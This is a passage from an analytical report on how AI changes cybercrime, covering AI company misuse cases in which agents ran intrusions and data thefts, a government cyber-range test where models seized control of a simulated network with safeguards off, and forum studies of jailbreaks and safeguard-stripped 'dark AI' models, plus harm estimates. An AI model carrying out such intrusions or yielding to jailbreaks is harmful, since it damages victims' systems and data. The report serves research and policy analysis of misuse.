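An account can score fairly high without harming anyone. The scores show how concerned Anthropic should be about an account, and Guru and colleagues say the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed. A rise in the share of riskier accounts therefore does not necessarily mean that damage has risen.

Better detection may also explain part of the rise, as they acknowledge. To explain all of it, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times better at finding the riskier accounts relative to the others, which seems a lot for six months. But if many accounts scored just below the boundary between low and medium risk, a small increase in the average score would have moved a large share of them into the higher category.

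People who used Claude for lateral movement scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for everyone. Guru and colleagues treat such use as the best single marker of a dangerous user. The scoring method probably creates part of this link, since someone already moving through a victim's network has more potential impact than someone writing code at home.

Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. The correlation for the number of techniques was similar, at 0.27. The highest-scoring account belonged to a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic had disclosed in November 2025. The account used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, but its operators had connected hacking tools to Claude so that Claude could carry out one stage of an attack after another by itself.

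### Intrusions run by AI agents

Anthropic's September 2026 cases show how far this way of working had spread. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates mostly got in with stolen passwords and keys. One, who also ran the stolen-card shop, used ten rented computers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for keys that developers had left inside. Another extracted the data of roughly 200 companies through one software provider. Login tokens let someone into an account without its password, and this affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of them, covering more than 40 organisations. This took about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

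The affiliates stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to pressure the company to pay. At an airline, they reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records.

The espionage group that Anthropic links to the Russian state had automated both its phishing and the rebuilding of its malware. AI workflows registered web addresses, configured servers, sent messages and watched for successful break-ins, while people mainly stepped in to adjust the workflows. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. It stole the complete software kit for a drone vision system, and it took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

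Detecting a piece of malware used to delay its makers, who had to notice the detection, write a new version and test it before they could resume work. If agents do all of that overnight, each detection helps defenders very little. Anthropic adds the qualification "at least in theory", and it doesn't report how long the rebuilt malware went undetected in victims' systems.

A Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, used AI agents to search for zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not know about and has not patched. Two of the group's operators were undergraduates. The agents examined the software inside network and security devices, proposed possible flaws, and wrote and tested exploits on the group's own copies. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group confirmed several unknown flaws in a major security product and built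 working exploits for several families of devices, but Anthropic does not say how many of those possible zero-days were real.

AI helped much more in some of these cases than in others. The Russian group could presumably have hired developers to rebuild its malware, so AI probably gave it speed more than new ability. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts of data, and the affiliates might have carried out many of the same break-ins more slowly. The students had some training, since one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. But a small group that included undergraduates would probably have struggled to examine so many devices by hand. Their case is the best evidence that AI can relieve the shortage of exploits, which Anthropic considers one of the main limits on hacking.

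The attackers still relied on familiar methods such as using stolen passwords, exploiting unpatched devices and phishing. Anthropic found that none of the operations depended on a wholly new technique. But a familiar technique can exploit a new flaw. The French-speaking activist used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, software that runs many websites, and the exploit worked on at least four victims' sites.

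People also kept control of the decisions that mattered most to them, including which targets to attack and how to make money from the results. This fits the first premise fairly well. An affiliate whose agents have copied data from 200 companies still has to threaten each company or find a buyer, so much of the data may never earn anything. It may resemble the surplus of stolen bank passwords that Florêncio and Herley described.

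But a theft can harm its victims even if the thief earns nothing. Companies have to investigate the theft and repair their systems, and passengers and customers lose control of their personal information. The ShinyHunters cases are therefore stronger evidence of greater harm, which is what uplift measures, than of higher criminal income.

Several of the most serious break-ins in Anthropic's report came from operations in which a person directed every step, so more AI autonomy did not always mean more damage.

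### A test network with no planted way in

The people in Anthropic's hacking cases used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which were not its most capable. The best evidence of what stronger models can do comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests them. AISI has models attack simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

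AISI then built Zero Energy, a harder range that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike the earlier range, it had no planted attack route. It also had separate corporate, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains that each model started with a network connection but no login. Each was told to gain administrative control of the research systems and received no further guidance.

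Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, but it might not always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time. On this network, though, the gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be luck.

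The models also formed hypotheses about how the protected services behaved, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges. This original work weakens the argument that AI only gives attackers easier access to what others have already made.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help. Nobody was monitoring the network, whereas security staff at a real company would have had a median of 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra and shut it out. A router configuration error also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, so they partly skipped the second stage of an intrusion. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud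 services that most organisations depend on.

Some of these differences may help the defender in the test. Real networks contain old software, forgotten accounts and employees who click on links, and Zero Energy had none of these. AISI also thought a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is necessary for estimating uplift.

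The security company Irregular tested the models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in one set of challenges, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category, so GPT-6 Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy did not extend to every well-defended target.

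OpenAI gives its "Critical" cyber rating to models that can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a high-level goal. AISI said its results supported that rating for both Astra models.

### How soon criminals could use similar models

Criminals do not need the strongest model if a slightly older one is good enough and nobody supervises it. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in AISI's 2025 tests. If the shorter gap still held, an open-weight model as capable as the Astra models might appear between spring and summer 2027. AISI warned, however, that its result did not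 predict whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps in ability.

AISI tracks the length of task that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026. Over a year, the first rate would make the tasks nearly three times as long, and the second almost six times.

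The delay before a model becomes freely available may matter less to criminals than the time they need to learn to use it. Some need only a cheap model and a ready-made framework, software that gives the model hacking tools and keeps it working through the stages of an attack. Several groups in Anthropic's report used frameworks that anyone can download.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Evidence from real victims took longer to appear than test results. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI could transform hacking within months. Software makers then issued patches at record rates, but Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that there had been no comparable rise in attacks by 22 September. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still expected attacks to grow, because attackers could use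 AI more freely than defenders.

During the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Although these were not crimes committed for profit, they showed that models could break into systems outside a laboratory, often without the advanced research that Zero Energy required.

The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned on 3 November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. According to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), experts had not yet seen attackers exploit flaws as fast as they were being found. Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes attackers across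 sectors increasingly delegating work to machines.

The two statements can both be true, because reports of incidents take time to reach the NCSC and because AI-assisted attacks can increase without attackers exploiting the newly discovered flaws. The NCSC's account supports the second explanation. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that none of the exploited weaknesses was new, and that the tools gave attackers no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. The gains were in speed, scale, persistence and cost. Attackers were combining the frameworks with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers, so the trade in stolen AI access was helping to supply the attacks.

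Attackers again gained mostly cheap labour, but they used it to break into systems, and organisations in several sectors reported incidents as a result. The rise therefore counts against the third premise, even though the methods were old. It is hard to say how strongly, because the NCSC did not report the number of attacks or the losses.

Security companies have described a similar rise, though they benefit when demand seems high. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reports that some could not keep up with the work and cited AI as the cause, although not all companies agreed.

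None of this evidence shows that criminals have used a model as strong as GPT-6.2 Astra in real attacks. The attacks that the NCSC described needed much less capability. Zero Energy is therefore more useful as evidence of what may follow than as an explanation of the autumn rise. Fixing well-known weaknesses would have prevented many of the attacks seen so far.

### Worms and the supply of elite exploits

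Some attacks do need exceptional skill, and a single one can do enormous damage. A worm is malware that spreads between computers without its makers having to attack each one. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, models data-damaging worms such as WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017. It identifies the main bottleneck as "elite exploits", which work against widely used software, give an attacker extensive control remotely, and spread without any user clicking on anything.

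The study drew on past cases and a pilot survey of security experts and skilled forecasters. It concluded that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop such exploits, the additional damage would plausibly reach billions of dollars a year. When respondents assumed the ability was widely available, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of expected damage from all worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

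These are a small group's judgements about a hypothetical situation, and the study stresses their uncertainty. But they show why a count of ordinary crimes could mislead. If a worm's makers want only to destroy data and are limited mainly by their access to elite exploits, cheaper infrastructure adds almost nothing to the harm, while better exploit research could add a great deal.

The 2026 evidence covers only parts of what such a worm would require. The Changsha group's agents found possible flaws in network devices, and the Astra models took control of a single simulated company. Neither result shows that a moderately skilled person could use AI to develop an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software. The experts in the survey thought the possibility serious enough to consider safeguards in advance, but disagreed about which ones and about when companies should release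 models with this ability.

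## What criminals on underground forums use AI for

Members of underground forums swap advice, advertise tools and complain about products that don't work, so the forums give a different view from the cases that AI companies choose to publish. Hughes and colleagues did the main independent study of AI on these forums. Their findings fit poorly with both the view that AI mainly helps attacks and the view that it mainly helps infrastructure.

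### How the researchers chose what to read

The study uses CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels. The researchers searched it for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", which means having an AI model write software from plain-language requests. They dropped threads that began before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which left 97,895 threads running to 10 December 2025.

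Many of these threads had little to do with AI, since the search terms also included "model" and "prompt". A topic model, software that groups texts on similar subjects, sorted the threads into 122 topics. Only 11 topics concerned AI, and none of them ever had more than 100 threads in a month.

Two researchers then read 3,203 threads: 300 drawn at random, 300 from across the topics, and 2,603 that a language model had picked out as discussions of AI coding. The third group was misleading by itself because it consisted of long, detailed conversations about programming, while the random threads showed more common uses that the model had missed. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions. The study is therefore a good guide to how forum members use AI, but it cannot show what share of them use it.

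### Little help with attacks

Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new software flaw or to make remote-control malware harder to detect. The groups hunting for flaws with AI agents by September 2026 were more skilled than most forum members.

Experienced programmers found AI useful, mostly for ordinary tasks they would otherwise have solved with a web search. Many of their success stories came from legitimate jobs and hobbies. Beginners struggled because they could not tell which part of the code had failed or what to ask for next. They could also get ready-made scripts cheaply or free, and many had joined for the company of other hackers, which a chatbot could not replace. When one member posted a recipe for disguising malware with the Chinese model DeepSeek, another suggested the disguise was weak, replying that such methods would let a security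 analyst finish the day's work in an hour.

Some sellers advertise "dark AI" chatbots as free of safeguards. Hughes and colleagues saw no significant evidence that anyone had learned to hack from one or built a working tool with it. Forum members begged for free access, speculated about the future and enjoyed getting the chatbots to discuss illegal subjects. People who said they had developed one widely reported product admitted it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT, and that anyone could get similar results from the same free model.

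*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found that only 32 of 16,106 listings collected from three underground forums involved open-weight models with their safeguards removed. Twenty of the 32 promoted applications such as WormGPT. Others explained how to set up such a model at home, which makes a subscription unnecessary.

The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* reports that the researchers see the more immediate danger in companies adopting poorly secured AI systems, which criminals could then attack with little skill. This is a forecast, and the forums contained almost no practical discussion of attacking such systems, apart from some talk of badly built websites.

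### Safeguards made misuse harder

Hughes and colleagues were surprised to find that the safeguards on mainstream chatbots were working fairly well. Forum members had early success with jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards, but from late 2024 they complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Some switched to open-weight models, on which a jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the model, but these were slower and less capable, and they needed expensive hardware. The gap in capability may be shrinking, since AISI found that open-weight models were catching up on cyber tasks.

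The complaints probably overstate how hard jailbreaking is. Someone with a working jailbreak has good reason to keep quiet about it, because the AI company may block it once it becomes public.

In 2023 one seller charged $1 for a fake nude image of a woman, or $75 for 90. Customers would have had little reason to pay if they could have got such images from any chatbot. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking these prices over time to see whether safeguards are holding. But cheaper computing and more competition would also push prices down, so a fall would not prove that safeguards had failed.

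### Less help with supporting work than expected

The researchers had expected AI to help criminals most with logistics and administration, where legitimate businesses were focusing much of their AI effort. Up to December 2025, they found almost no discussion of AI agents that could set up servers, run booters, manage botnets (networks of infected computers) or cash out. Nobody seemed to be selling these services either. This counts against the second premise, that criminals use AI for supporting work, at least on these forums and in that period.

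Members mostly used AI in small money-making schemes that already depended on automation.

| Scheme | What AI contributed | What still held members back |
|---|---|---|
| Search spam, meaning websites built to attract searches and earn advertising money | Articles in bulk | Search engines marked down obvious AI text, so people had to edit it |
| Social media bots | Posts and more human-like behaviour | Platforms banned accounts that grew too quickly |
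| Romance scams and sexual chat under a false identity | Messages, images, cloned voices and some live face-swapping | Customers had become suspicious of automated replies |
| E-books | Outlines and drafts | People still had to edit them |

Even these uses are weak evidence that criminals earn more. Search spammers said their earnings had fallen, partly because Google now answered many queries with its own AI summaries, so they used AI to produce more pages. If income per page falls from $1 a month to 25 cents, a spammer who uses AI to make three times as many pages still earns less than before.

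Romance scammers faced a similar problem because some potential victims had started talking to companion chatbots instead. One forum member predicted that 4,995 out of 5,000 people who tried to copy a successful AI-generated "influencer" would fail, because the company behind the original had paid for advertising and fake followers. On that account, the hard part was attracting an audience, and AI pictures did little to help with that.

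AI was most useful for hiding the patterns that reveal automation. Platforms and spam filters look for repeated wording and regular timing, and a language model can word every message differently. Varying messages this way counts as infrastructure when it keeps a stock of fake accounts alive for many schemes, and as attack capability when it gets a particular deceptive message past a victim's spam filter. Forum members already knew how to imitate human behaviour by adding random delays and building up activity slowly, so AI improved an existing skill.

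### What changed in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads. They read 575 threads from the new sample. From January, members adopted Claude in large numbers, mainly for the ordinary programming that an illegal business needs. They also began discussing agents, mostly for dull maintenance and for running bots. Phone farms, which use many real handsets to get round platforms' limits on each device, became much more prominent.

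The revised study therefore places most of the disruptive use of AI in logistics and automation, especially bot farming, scam emails and social fraud. This supports the second premise better than the 2025 data did. But forum members often announced software they had finished with AI and then complained that they could not make money from it, as one would expect if programming had never been their bottleneck.

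Many forum members were also losing legitimate income as freelance programming work became scarcer and prices fell. Hughes and colleagues think layoffs could push skilled developers into crime, and that this might be AI's most important effect on crime. Unemployed programmers would ease the kind of staff shortage that booter operators faced. So far the evidence is mainly forum members' worries about their jobs.

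### "Stand-Alone Complex" or "Vibercrime"

The study describes two possible futures. In one, the "Stand-Alone Complex", named after a *Ghost in the Shell* anime series, one person could buy a package of AI agents to do much of the work that criminals now pay one another for. People would still have to keep the unreliable agents running, and rival operators would compete harder for infected machines, hosting and customers.

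"Vibercrime" describes criminals adopting coding assistants piecemeal, without much change to their businesses. Skilled programmers maintain more projects, and beginners flood the market with fragile software they do not understand. The researchers also expected this to reduce the skill needed to enter crime and the staff needed to run a criminal business.

The forum data are closer to the Vibercrime scenario than to the Stand-Alone Complex. By mid-2026 coding assistants had spread and members were complaining about code they could not maintain, but beginners still got little out of the assistants, which doesn't fit Vibercrime. The bot farms are a modest step towards the Stand-Alone Complex. The ShinyHunters affiliate who used AI both to steal data and to run a card shop resembles that scenario more than anything the researchers found on the forums does.

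### Would useful tools leave a visible trade?

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that criminals might use AI without discussing it, but argue that if the tools were really useful, somebody would be selling them, or at least guides and set-up help. There is good precedent for this, since Zeus was difficult to run and that created a trade in running it for other people.

The lack of a visible forum trade in AI tools for running criminal servers is stronger evidence that AI isn't useful for this if useful tools would be likely to produce such a trade. Suppose, with invented figures, that we start with a 50% chance that AI is useful for running these servers, and that useless tools would still produce a visible trade 10% of the time through hype. If useful tools would produce one 80% of the time, finding none lowers the chance that they are useful to about 18%. If useful tools would produce one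 only 30% of the time, finding none lowers the chance to only about 44%.

There are good reasons to choose a figure below 80% for general-purpose AI. When members asked for bots that could browse marketplaces like a person, others told them to use the AI companies' own agents. A criminal who can do the job with Claude doesn't need a special product, so sellers would offer access to Claude instead, and the forums do have an active market in AI accounts. ReliaQuest, a security company, also found that much of the underground market was for access, because building a reliable criminal tool was expensive and difficult. The administrator of The Gentlemen built his affiliates' control panel with an AI coding tool, and outsiders know this only because the group's chats leaked.

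Criminals may also discuss a method less once it works. Discussion of using AI to write articles for search spam peaked early and then declined, and Hughes and colleagues interpret the decline this way. But that decline followed a burst of discussion, and they found no comparable burst about agents for criminal servers before 2026.

The study may also miss professional criminals, because the forums it covered were open to anyone. After the seizure of RAMP, a forum used by ransomware groups, Rapid7 expected these groups to gather in smaller spaces that recruit by referral. Flashpoint, which sells intelligence about criminals, says those who run models on their own machines no longer need to buy access on public forums.

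Group-IB, another security company, monitored closed forums and scammers' chats and found at least three sellers offering dark AI models for $30 to $200 a month, probably to more than 1,000 users in total. Vendors in closed Chinese-speaking Telegram channels supplied live face-swapping to fraud networks, mainly in Southeast Asia, while talk on the open forums of deepfakes in commercial fraud was largely speculation. One seller offered call-centre software that listened to scam calls, suggested replies and tracked each worker's performance. Group-IB sells fraud protection, so it may have an interest in overstating the threat, but its account of the software is consistent with what scam workers told Gressel and colleagues about using AI to draft replies.

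If a use of AI doesn't come up on the forums, that is therefore fairly strong evidence that small-time criminals aren't using it and that no one is selling specialised tools for it, since those tools need buyers. It is weak evidence about organised groups, which have no reason to advertise. The data now cover the early 2026 models, but they stop two months before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC dated to September.

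### What other forum studies counted

Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) analysed more than 160 forum conversations in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*. Paquette works for the security company Flare. Hughes and colleagues note that forum members mostly tried to jailbreak or adapt mainstream models and had little success with dark AI. According to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, call-centre automation featured prominently and fewer threads dealt with malware. Dupont expects fraudsters to profit from AI sooner than malware writers.

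*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) seems to point the other way. The researchers searched posts and comments from 2018 to January 2026 in nine fraud and hacking communities on the dark-web forum Dread for 32 AI-related expressions. Only 1,102 of about 373,000 posts and comments matched, and 62% of the matches came from the hacking community. The bank fraud and money laundering communities are small, but together they had only eight matches, compared with about 52 if they had matched at the average rate.

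However, mentions of AI on forums are a poor measure of how much criminals use it. Hackers like discussing new technology, and a launderer who translates messages with ChatGPT has little reason to say so. Sundriyal and colleagues cannot tell whether the gap reflects a limit on AI's usefulness, a delay in adoption or reluctance to discuss such work in semi-public places.

Security companies' counts often suggest much faster growth. CSO Online's *AI tools becoming hot commodities on ransomware marketplaces* (2026) reports that Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, counted 38 posts about AI tools in December 2025 and 1,486 in February 2026. But 50 sellers who each posted the same advert in 30 places would account for the whole February figure, so the increase would not necessarily show the visible trade that Hughes and colleagues had not found. Sellers also relabel old products. Sophos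 describes an updated version of Cobalt Strike, a security-testing program that criminals misuse, whose main AI feature was a connection to Claude. Sophos thought such features mostly added convenience. It also noticed more offers since January to hire people who could use AI on others' behalf, which are better evidence of demand because the advertiser is offering to pay.

Some security companies give measured accounts of criminal AI use despite their commercial interest in alarm. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* (2026) reports that at least seven forums had threads dedicated to AI-powered attacks, but says criminals cannot yet fully automate them. Intel 471's *2026 Cyber Threat Trends & Outlook* calls AI "an accelerator, not the engine" of crime for profit. SentinelOne's *LLMs & Ransomware* reaches a similar conclusion about ransomware groups, and warns that outsiders know very little about how attackers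 use language models because most of the evidence comes from AI companies.

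## Comparing the two kinds of uplift

Forum posts and misuse reports give some idea of what criminals use AI for, but little idea of how much harm AI adds. Money is the obvious way to compare help with infrastructure and help with attacks, because it is the only measure with figures for most types of crime. The result depends on whether we count what criminals earn or what victims lose.

### The size of the problem before AI

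AI that increases a small type of crime by half may do less harm than AI that increases a large one by 2%, so comparing the two kinds of uplift requires estimating how much harm each type of crime already does. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviews 27 estimates, which range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year, and then builds its own estimate of about $500 billion a year in total, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

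| Part of the total | Annual estimate | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Money taken from individuals | $200 billion | A 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults |
| Businesses' and institutions' losses and repair costs | $200 billion | A UK government survey of 2,180 businesses |
| Spending on prevention | $100 billion | Market research firms' figures for security spending |

Both surveys required a lot of extrapolation to cover the world. In the UK survey, 43% of businesses experienced a breach or attack in the past year, 16% of those suffered a harmful outcome, and their worst incident cost £8,260 on average. Averaged over all businesses, this is about $726 each. Lukosiute and colleagues tripled that figure to allow for other incidents, which was a judgement, and then scaled it up by the size of the public sector and the world economy.

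The estimate for individuals is just as sensitive. The American survey asked about six types of crime, and the calculation assumes that these make up 30% of cybercrime against individuals. Lukosiute and colleagues also give a figure of 14% for 2024, and using it would raise the total for individuals from about $200 billion to more than $400 billion.

On the central estimate, AI would have to increase cybercrime by 20% to add $100 billion of damage a year, by 2% to add $10 billion, and by 0.2% to add $1 billion. An increase of $10 billion or less would be undetectable in the totals, because the range of estimates is $900 billion wide.

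Almost every fraud needs both infrastructure and an attack, so these figures do not separate the two. AI that increased individuals' fraud losses by 5% would add $10 billion a year, whether it helped scammers write to more people or supplied the accounts to receive more payments. The type of crime does make a large difference. Ransomware victims paid about $820 million in 2025, so even doubling those payments would add less than $1 billion.

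### Why reported fraud dwarfs reported ransomware

In police figures, losses from fraud appear far larger than losses from break-ins. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Online fraud accounted for $17.7 billion, almost 85% of the losses reported there, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). The table takes its ransomware figure from Security Point Break (2026) and the rest from the FBI's list of the costliest crimes.

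| Type of crime | Losses reported for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion |
| Business email compromise (false payment requests sent to companies) | $3 billion |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2.1 billion |
| Personal data breach | $1.3 billion |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | $929 million |
| Data breach | $435 million |
| Ransomware | $32.3 million |

On these figures, online fraud cost more than 500 times as much as ransomware, but the comparison is misleading because many ransomware victims left out lost business, downtime and repairs, as the FBI acknowledges. More than 3,600 people and organisations complained of ransomware, and their reported losses of $32.3 million average only about $9,000 each. In *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, The Record puts the damage from a single attack, on the carmaker Jaguar Land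 Rover, at more than $2.5 billion. That is about three times what all the world's ransomware victims are known to have paid in ransoms that year.

A fraud victim usually knows how much money left the account and has a good reason to tell the police quickly, because a bank may still be able to freeze the money. A company whose factory has stopped may take months to work out the cost and may prefer not to publicise the attack. In the UK survey, repair and other follow-up costs made up £5,150 of the average £8,260 cost.

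Under-reporting alone probably does not explain the gap. A former head of IC3 thought in 2016 that only 10% to 12% of American victims complained, and other estimates put the reporting rate for businesses at 10% to 18%.

Some of the harm from break-ins also appears as fraud. Thieves often steal personal data to sell to fraudsters, who use it to take money from victims' bank accounts or cards. Bank and card fraud accounted for about $38 of the $49 that the average respondent to the American survey lost in a year. We don't know how much of that began with a break-in, but any part that did would move from fraud losses to intrusion losses.

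A rough calculation gives a fairer comparison. Sophos's annual ransomware survey (2026) found that recovery cost victims $1.7 million on average. In the second quarter of 2026, ransomware groups claimed victims at a rate of about 9,100 a year, which would put recovery costs at about $15 billion a year. This is probably too high, because some victims suffered only data theft. Fraud against individuals would still cost about 13 times as much, but that is far less than 500 times.

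The FBI also counted complaints related to AI for the first time. There were 22,364, with losses of almost $893 million. This is about 4% of all reported losses, but it is a poor estimate of uplift and could be too low or too high. Victims might recognise a cloned voice, but they cannot tell that AI translated a scammer's messages or opened the account that received their money. Some victims would also have lost the money without AI.

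### What each source can see

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to break into a clinic's billing supplier and sells the patients' records on a forum. A gang buys the records, uses a free AI model to write letters to lenders, and takes out loans in the patients' names. The first model's developer may see the break-in, researchers watching the forum may see an advert for the records, and police may see loan fraud. Each would accurately record part of the crime, but together they might count it three times.

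| Evidence | What it covers well | What it tends to miss | Likely tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' misuse reports | Their own users | Open-weight models, and requests that look like ordinary business | Towards attacks |
| Underground forums | Public talk among smaller criminals | Organised groups, and routine uses that nobody bothers to mention | Towards hacking, and towards low use overall |
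| Complaints to police | Money that victims know they lost | Downtime, spying, and AI that victims did not notice | Towards fraud |
| Cryptocurrency tracing | Payments to known criminal wallets | Bank transfers, and harm without a payment | Towards extortion and cryptocurrency scams |

The bias in misuse reports could be large. Suppose 100 hackers and 1,000 scammers use a company's model, and the company catches half of the hackers but only one in 20 scammers, because the scammers' requests look harmless. It would find 50 of each. A reader might conclude that the two uses were equally common, although there were ten times as many scammers.

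Police figures have almost the opposite fault. They record the results of supporting work fairly well when it ends in a bank transfer, but include little of what AI agents do inside a company's network. The sources therefore cannot simply be averaged. It is weak evidence that AI mainly helps attacks if a misuse report contains many hacking cases, or that it mainly helps infrastructure if the fraud total is large.

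### Cheaper break-ins and reluctant payers

Anthropic argues that AI agents reduce the cost and skill that each attack requires while "leaving potential payoffs largely unchanged", and it expects attackers to pursue targets that were previously not worth the effort. A defender of the first premise can add that if break-ins become cheap and easy, attackers will soon have more access and stolen data than they can turn into money, much as thieves once had more bank passwords than money mules. Cashing out would then limit their income, so AI that helped with it would be worth more to them than AI that helped with more break-ins.

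Ransomware is a good test because other people have measured each part of it. A gang's income is

*N* × *p* × *R*

where *N* is the number of victims, *p* is the share who pay and *R* is the average payment. Cheaper break-ins increase *N*, and the argument predicts that income will rise much less than *N* does.

That is roughly what happened in 2025. The number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by 50%, according to the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis. The share of victims who paid had already fallen from 78.9% in 2022 to 63.8% in 2024, as Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports, and in 2025 it dropped to 28.8%. Together, the two changes in 2025 imply that about a third fewer victims paid (1.5 × 28.8 ÷ 63.8 ≈ 0.68).

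Total ransomware payments hardly changed in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* compares the first count for 2025, $820 million, with a revised figure for 2024, $892 million. Chainalysis's first count for 2024 was $813 million, about 1% below the first count for 2025. Chainalysis expects the 2025 figure to reach $900 million as it identifies more payments, which would be about 1% above the revised 2024 figure. Fewer victims paid, so those who did must have paid around 50% more on average.

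These figures do not show that AI caused any of the changes. Chainalysis attributes the refusals partly to better incident response and closer scrutiny from regulators. The count of claimed attacks is also unreliable, because gangs exaggerate and mostly name victims who have not paid. All the changes also came before the rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026.

The price of access to a company's network also fell, from about $1,400 to $439, as one would expect if break-ins were becoming easier. The price may also have fallen because the access being sold was poorer.

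More recent evidence suggests why victims are refusing to pay. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) draws on the company's work helping victims respond to extortion. In the second quarter of 2026, only 15% of its clients who had suffered data theft alone paid, down from 19% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows*. Victims who pay in these cases get a promise that the data will be deleted, and criminals have broken such promises. When police took down the LockBit group in 2024, they found data that it had promised to delete. In June 2026, a group called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue. Someone reportedly paid a ransom, but a second gang had kept samples of the data and the victims' names.

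Coveware also says that thieves often steal the same customer data more than once in a year. If AI makes bulk theft even easier, each theft could become less valuable, because a company has less reason to pay when another gang may already have a copy.

So the limit on this kind of extortion has moved to a later stage, as the argument predicts, but that stage is the victim's decision to pay, and cheaper laundering would not persuade anyone to pay. Laundering seems plentiful. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports a Chainalysis estimate that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, $16.1 billion of it through Chinese-language networks. The $82 billion is about 100 times the total that ransomware victims paid.

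Fraud by bank transfer is different, because the original argument about mules still holds reasonably well there. In 2025 an FBI team that asks banks to stop suspicious transfers handled 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion and froze $679 million, or 58%. The fraudsters had already deceived their victims but lost most of the money, so faster forwarding or more accounts would have been worth a great deal to them.

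### When better attacks pay more

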